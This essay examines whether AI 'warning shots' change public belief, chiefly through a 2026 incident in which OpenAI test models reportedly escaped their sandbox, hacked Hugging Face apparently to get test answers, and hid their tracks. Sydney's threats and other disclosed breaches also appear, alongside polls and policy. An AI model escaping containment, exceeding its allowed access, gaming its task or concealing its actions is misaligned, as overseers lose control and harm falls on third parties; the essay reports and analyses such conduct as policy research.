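Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot by definition does no serious harm, so it will look incompetent or even sweet. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them, because the child is weak and will almost certainly grow up to be a decent person. An AI system may also be weak, but nobody can promise how its successors will turn out. Someone who says he will worry about AI after a warning shot is only saying that he will believe in the danger once something convinces him. Similarly, some people see the Cold War's nuclear near misses as lucky escapes, while others see them as proof that the danger was exaggerated.

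A study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues suggests how firmly sceptics can hold their view. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.10%, and said that a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage would raise it only to 0.25%. This implies they thought such incidents would be only about two and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. They may have expected governments to respond well, which would be a good reason for not raising their estimate further.

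The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects survivable disasters to come from weaker AI systems, and says people could respond to the wrong thing. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real problem was misuse, and ask for permission to build better AI for fighting pandemics. COVID-19 drew the whole world's attention to dangerous viruses, yet by August 2025 it hadn't led to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

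The same source gives an example of an excessive response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. On this account, an incident mostly helps people who already have a goal.

### Sydney and Moltbook

In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes the heavy press coverage that followed and how two prominent sceptics, the podcast host Russ Roberts and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, grew more worried. Marcus was troubled by how quickly Microsoft and OpenAI were releasing their systems. This is some evidence that an incident can worry people who have resisted arguments, though both men discussed AI in public for a living and had more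 reason than most to follow the story.

Microsoft kept adjusting its Sydney chatbot, and people set Sydney's outbursts to music and turned them into memes. The investor Marc Andreessen was still posting "FREE SYDNEY" in August 2024, so Sydney held some people's attention for a year and a half, but as a comic character. Gwern thinks this made the original threats impossible to take seriously, even though Microsoft had only patched the behaviour and later models could imitate it.

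Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, was also easy to treat as entertainment. Visitors could read what looked like agents talking to each other, but couldn't easily tell how much of it people had written or prompted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, but it didn't yet know who was responsible. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, "no one really cared" until 21 July, when OpenAI said that its own models had done it. The break-in was no worse than before, but the story now involved one of the best-known companies in the world.

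While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got out of their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths to achieve a narrow testing goal.

This incident matches the argument for AI risk much more closely than Sydney's threats did. Like the system that designs a nuclear power plant, the models had a limited task and no malice, and they took something without permission because it would help them do it. The likeness is imperfect because OpenAI had told them to attempt difficult attacks, so a sceptic could say that they followed instructions and only hit the wrong target.

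At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, investigators found that nearly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face and had tried to hide what they had done, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. OpenAI and other companies later admitted to further escapes, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

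### From July to December

News outlets with very different politics covered the Hugging Face story. *Rogue AI!* (Jones, 2026), a cartoonist's account of a Senate hearing, links to reports by the *New York Times*, Vox, Fox News and the conservative Daily Wire. The range of outlets doesn't show how many people noticed the story.

Most people in Engagious' focus groups that summer hadn't heard of the break-in. But in a September poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Focus groups are small, and people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. Still, famous executives' reactions to the break-in may have reached more people than news of the break-in itself.

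People typically search for a big story for about a week, but the Senate was still examining the break-in ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The story lasted because reporters had new events to cover, such as another company's disclosure, an investigators' report and a senator's letter. AI risk had usually lacked such events. The later incidents may also have received more coverage because they came soon after a similar one, as disasters did in Eisensee and Strömberg's study.

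By December the break-in had become background to other stories. In the first week of that month, Congress questioned the head of the chipmaker Nvidia over a spying scandal. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) mentions the summer's attacks in one sentence near the top, without naming Hugging Face, but it also discusses superintelligence and quotes Stuart Russell on the chance that human life ends. Wilson would expect a scandal about an AI company's boss to push such warnings out of the news. Here it gave reporters a chance to repeat them, though one article can't show that this was typical.

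A better test would be to count daily articles and Google searches from July to December, separately for the break-in and for loss of control. If the counts for the break-in fell but those for loss of control stayed high, the incident would have drawn lasting attention to AI risk even after people forgot its details.

### Breach, scandal or warning?

Many early accounts treated the incident as a security breach. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf called it a wake-up call and said other companies should strengthen their defences, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. Security specialists blamed OpenAI for a badly built test environment. One of them, Martin Boone, said the incident looked like human error and should never have happened, according to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026).

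Human error and AI risk can both explain an incident, although people often offered human error as the alternative. Those who fear losing control of AI expect hurried people to make mistakes while handling systems that are good at exploiting those mistakes.

Others saw the incident as a company scandal. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the test, its goal and the conditions, including leaving some safeguards off. This view gained support in late September, when the *New York Times* reported that executives had ignored warnings from two employees months before the incident. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, compared the affair with the Ford Pinto, a car notorious for a safety scandal, and wanted OpenAI's management replaced. Sydney had also worried Marcus,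 and both times the companies' conduct alarmed him as much as the AI's abilities.

Some critics thought OpenAI was advertising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times that the company had been calling its technology dangerous since 2019 to suggest that it was powerful and worth investing in. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it shifts the blame from the company to the model. Three months later, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI simply hadn't restricted the agents properly, and that commentators had panicked because they accepted the company's version.

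A desire for publicity can't explain the break-in, though it may explain how OpenAI worded its announcement. Hugging Face had reported an attack by an autonomous AI system five days before the announcement, when it didn't yet know that OpenAI was involved. A company seeking favourable attention would also be unlikely to want a Senate investigation.

By September, some politicians and reporters were connecting the incident with AI risk. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) begins with lawmakers' worries about "existential risk". *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley used recent warnings of that risk to support his investigation. However, Axios filed *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026), which broke the news of the investigation, under topics that included data breaches and cybersecurity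 but not AI safety.

Many articles mixed these interpretations, so anyone counting them would have to let one article belong to several groups. The mixture may have helped advocates, because a conservative senator, for example, could begin with an American company's recklessness and go on to discuss loss of control without first saying he believed AI could cause human extinction.

The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, written by an employee of the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people talk about public issues, criticizes policymakers for speaking of the agents as if they were characters from *Terminator 2*. If people imagine a villain, they think about how to catch and punish it instead of how to regulate the company that built it. The article also warns that describing AI as unstoppable makes regulation seem pointless.

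### What the polls can show

Americans were uneasy about AI well before July. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number saw AI as doing more harm than good in their daily lives. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears in April, 52% said they were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, and 50% said the same about the economy, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. These two fears ranked third and seventh, ahead of many older ones. Widespread worry in a September poll would therefore not show by itself that the incidents had any effect.

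Reuters/Ipsos repeated the same question from March onwards, which makes its figures more useful. In September, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure in the series. The Straits Times gives a September sample of 1,277. If the August sample was the same size, the margin of error for the difference between the two polls is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

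The three-point rise could therefore be due to chance. Even a real rise wouldn't measure the public's first reaction to the break-in, because OpenAI had announced the break-in before the August poll.

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development and 13% said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also reporting a September poll, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

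*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October poll in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. This roughly fits the idea that people learned from the summer's events that AI can hack, but not that it could escape control for good. It could also be that they always found hacking easier to believe. Pollsters would have needed to ask the same question in June to tell the difference.

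A third is still a large share for something as extreme as human extinction. Even after incidents that alarmed senators in both parties, Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to see a high risk of it, by 40% to 24%.

### What the government did

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, two lawmakers proposed that AI companies be required to keep a way to slow, pause or switch off their most powerful systems, according to Straight Arrow. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions in September, with answers due by 1 October. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules.

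Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, listed on the Senate Homeland Security Committee's website as *Rogue AI* (2026). According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, the senators asked how rogue agents would contribute to cyberattacks and how the law could hold developers responsible. So despite its title, the hearing was mostly about the breach and the company.

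At the end of September, President Trump signed an accord with the heads of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though he had told a technology conference two weeks earlier that fears of AI taking over were a hoax. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors. In November his AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks by AI, but the administration announced no mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK.

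In early December AP still described the accord as voluntary, and expected Democrats to try for binding rules after taking control of Congress in January. Five months is a short time for Congress, which had done little with a 2024 bipartisan report on AI and had repeatedly failed to pass a bill on children's online safety. The incidents clearly got officials' attention but did not quickly lead to a law, and it is too early to say whether they will.

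The official response also fits the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fairly well. The task force treated the danger as one of cyberattacks, to be remedied by better defence and reporting. Sanders did target superintelligence, but he had met the book's authors in February, months before the break-in. According to the book's website, a minor disaster would lead to a ban only if people were already starting to worry about superintelligence, as Sanders was.

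### Too many events at once

Suppose the rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real. Several things might have caused it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches |
| August | Investigators report on the attack; 36% see AI's impact as negative |
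| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announces his resignation |
| 10 September | News of Hawley's investigation breaks |
| Mid-September | Heads of AI companies call for a slowdown |
| 20 September | Reuters/Ipsos finishes its next poll; 39% see AI's impact as negative |

Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. AP thought that lawmakers were responding to him as well as to the break-in. People also worried about things unrelated to rogue agents. Saad found that fear of losing one's job to technology had risen over the year, and data centres were an election issue.

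A researcher can't solve this by subtracting the effect of the resignation and the executives' statements, even if she could measure it, because the incidents may have helped cause both. Altman said this was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", and he talked about it when he said AI development might need pacing. If the break-in frightened company heads and they then frightened the public, a study that removed the executives' influence would underestimate the break-in's effect.

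Pollsters could get closer to an answer with a survey that was already under way when the news broke. People interviewed on 20 July should resemble people interviewed on 22 July, except that the second group could have heard OpenAI's announcement. Weekly polls are the second-best option. The Economist and YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 Americans from 25 to 27 July. If that poll repeated a question about AI from two weeks earlier, few other events could explain a change in the answers. This would measure only the immediate effect of the announcement, not any effect of the executives' later statements.

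### Preparing for an unclear incident

If people interpret an incident according to what they already believe, advocates can do some of their most useful work before it happens. As with a demonstration, they could ask lawmakers in advance what would change their minds and what they would do in response. For example, a senator might agree that if a company's model copied itself to outside computers, the company should have to stop testing until independent investigators had reported.

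Investigators also need their powers before an incident happens. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts AI companies with NASA, which traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA later succeeded in six of its seven attempts to land on the Moon. Nobody understands how an AI model works inside as well as NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft, so an AI investigation can't be as complete. But it can establish who turned off a safeguard, who ignored a warning and when a company first knew. A legal duty to report escapes would also help, since companies disclosed some of the 2026 incidents weeks or months late. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants Congress to look for failures across the whole system to inform regulation, which is easier if the evidence still exists.

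Advocates need to prepare their explanation as well as their policy. The first reports of an incident are often incomplete, and someone who calls it proof of coming extinction may look foolish if a badly configured test turns out to be part of the cause. It would be safer to say at once which facts would make the incident more or less worrying. In the Hugging Face incident, the attempts to cover tracks were a reason for more worry, while OpenAI's instruction to hack was a reason for less.

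People who spend years preparing for a warning shot may mistake ordinary software faults for one, or begin to hope for an incident. They may also put off work that doesn't depend on one happening.

But public attention to an incident can fade a great deal even when the incident is far worse than a break-in. In the month after the attacks of 11 September, 46% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem, but by August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). These figures don't show how quickly the concern faded, but the United States had invaded Afghanistan by October 2001, when 92% of Americans supported the invasion. Advocates who wait for an AI incident before drafting a law may finish it when far fewer people are still asking for one.
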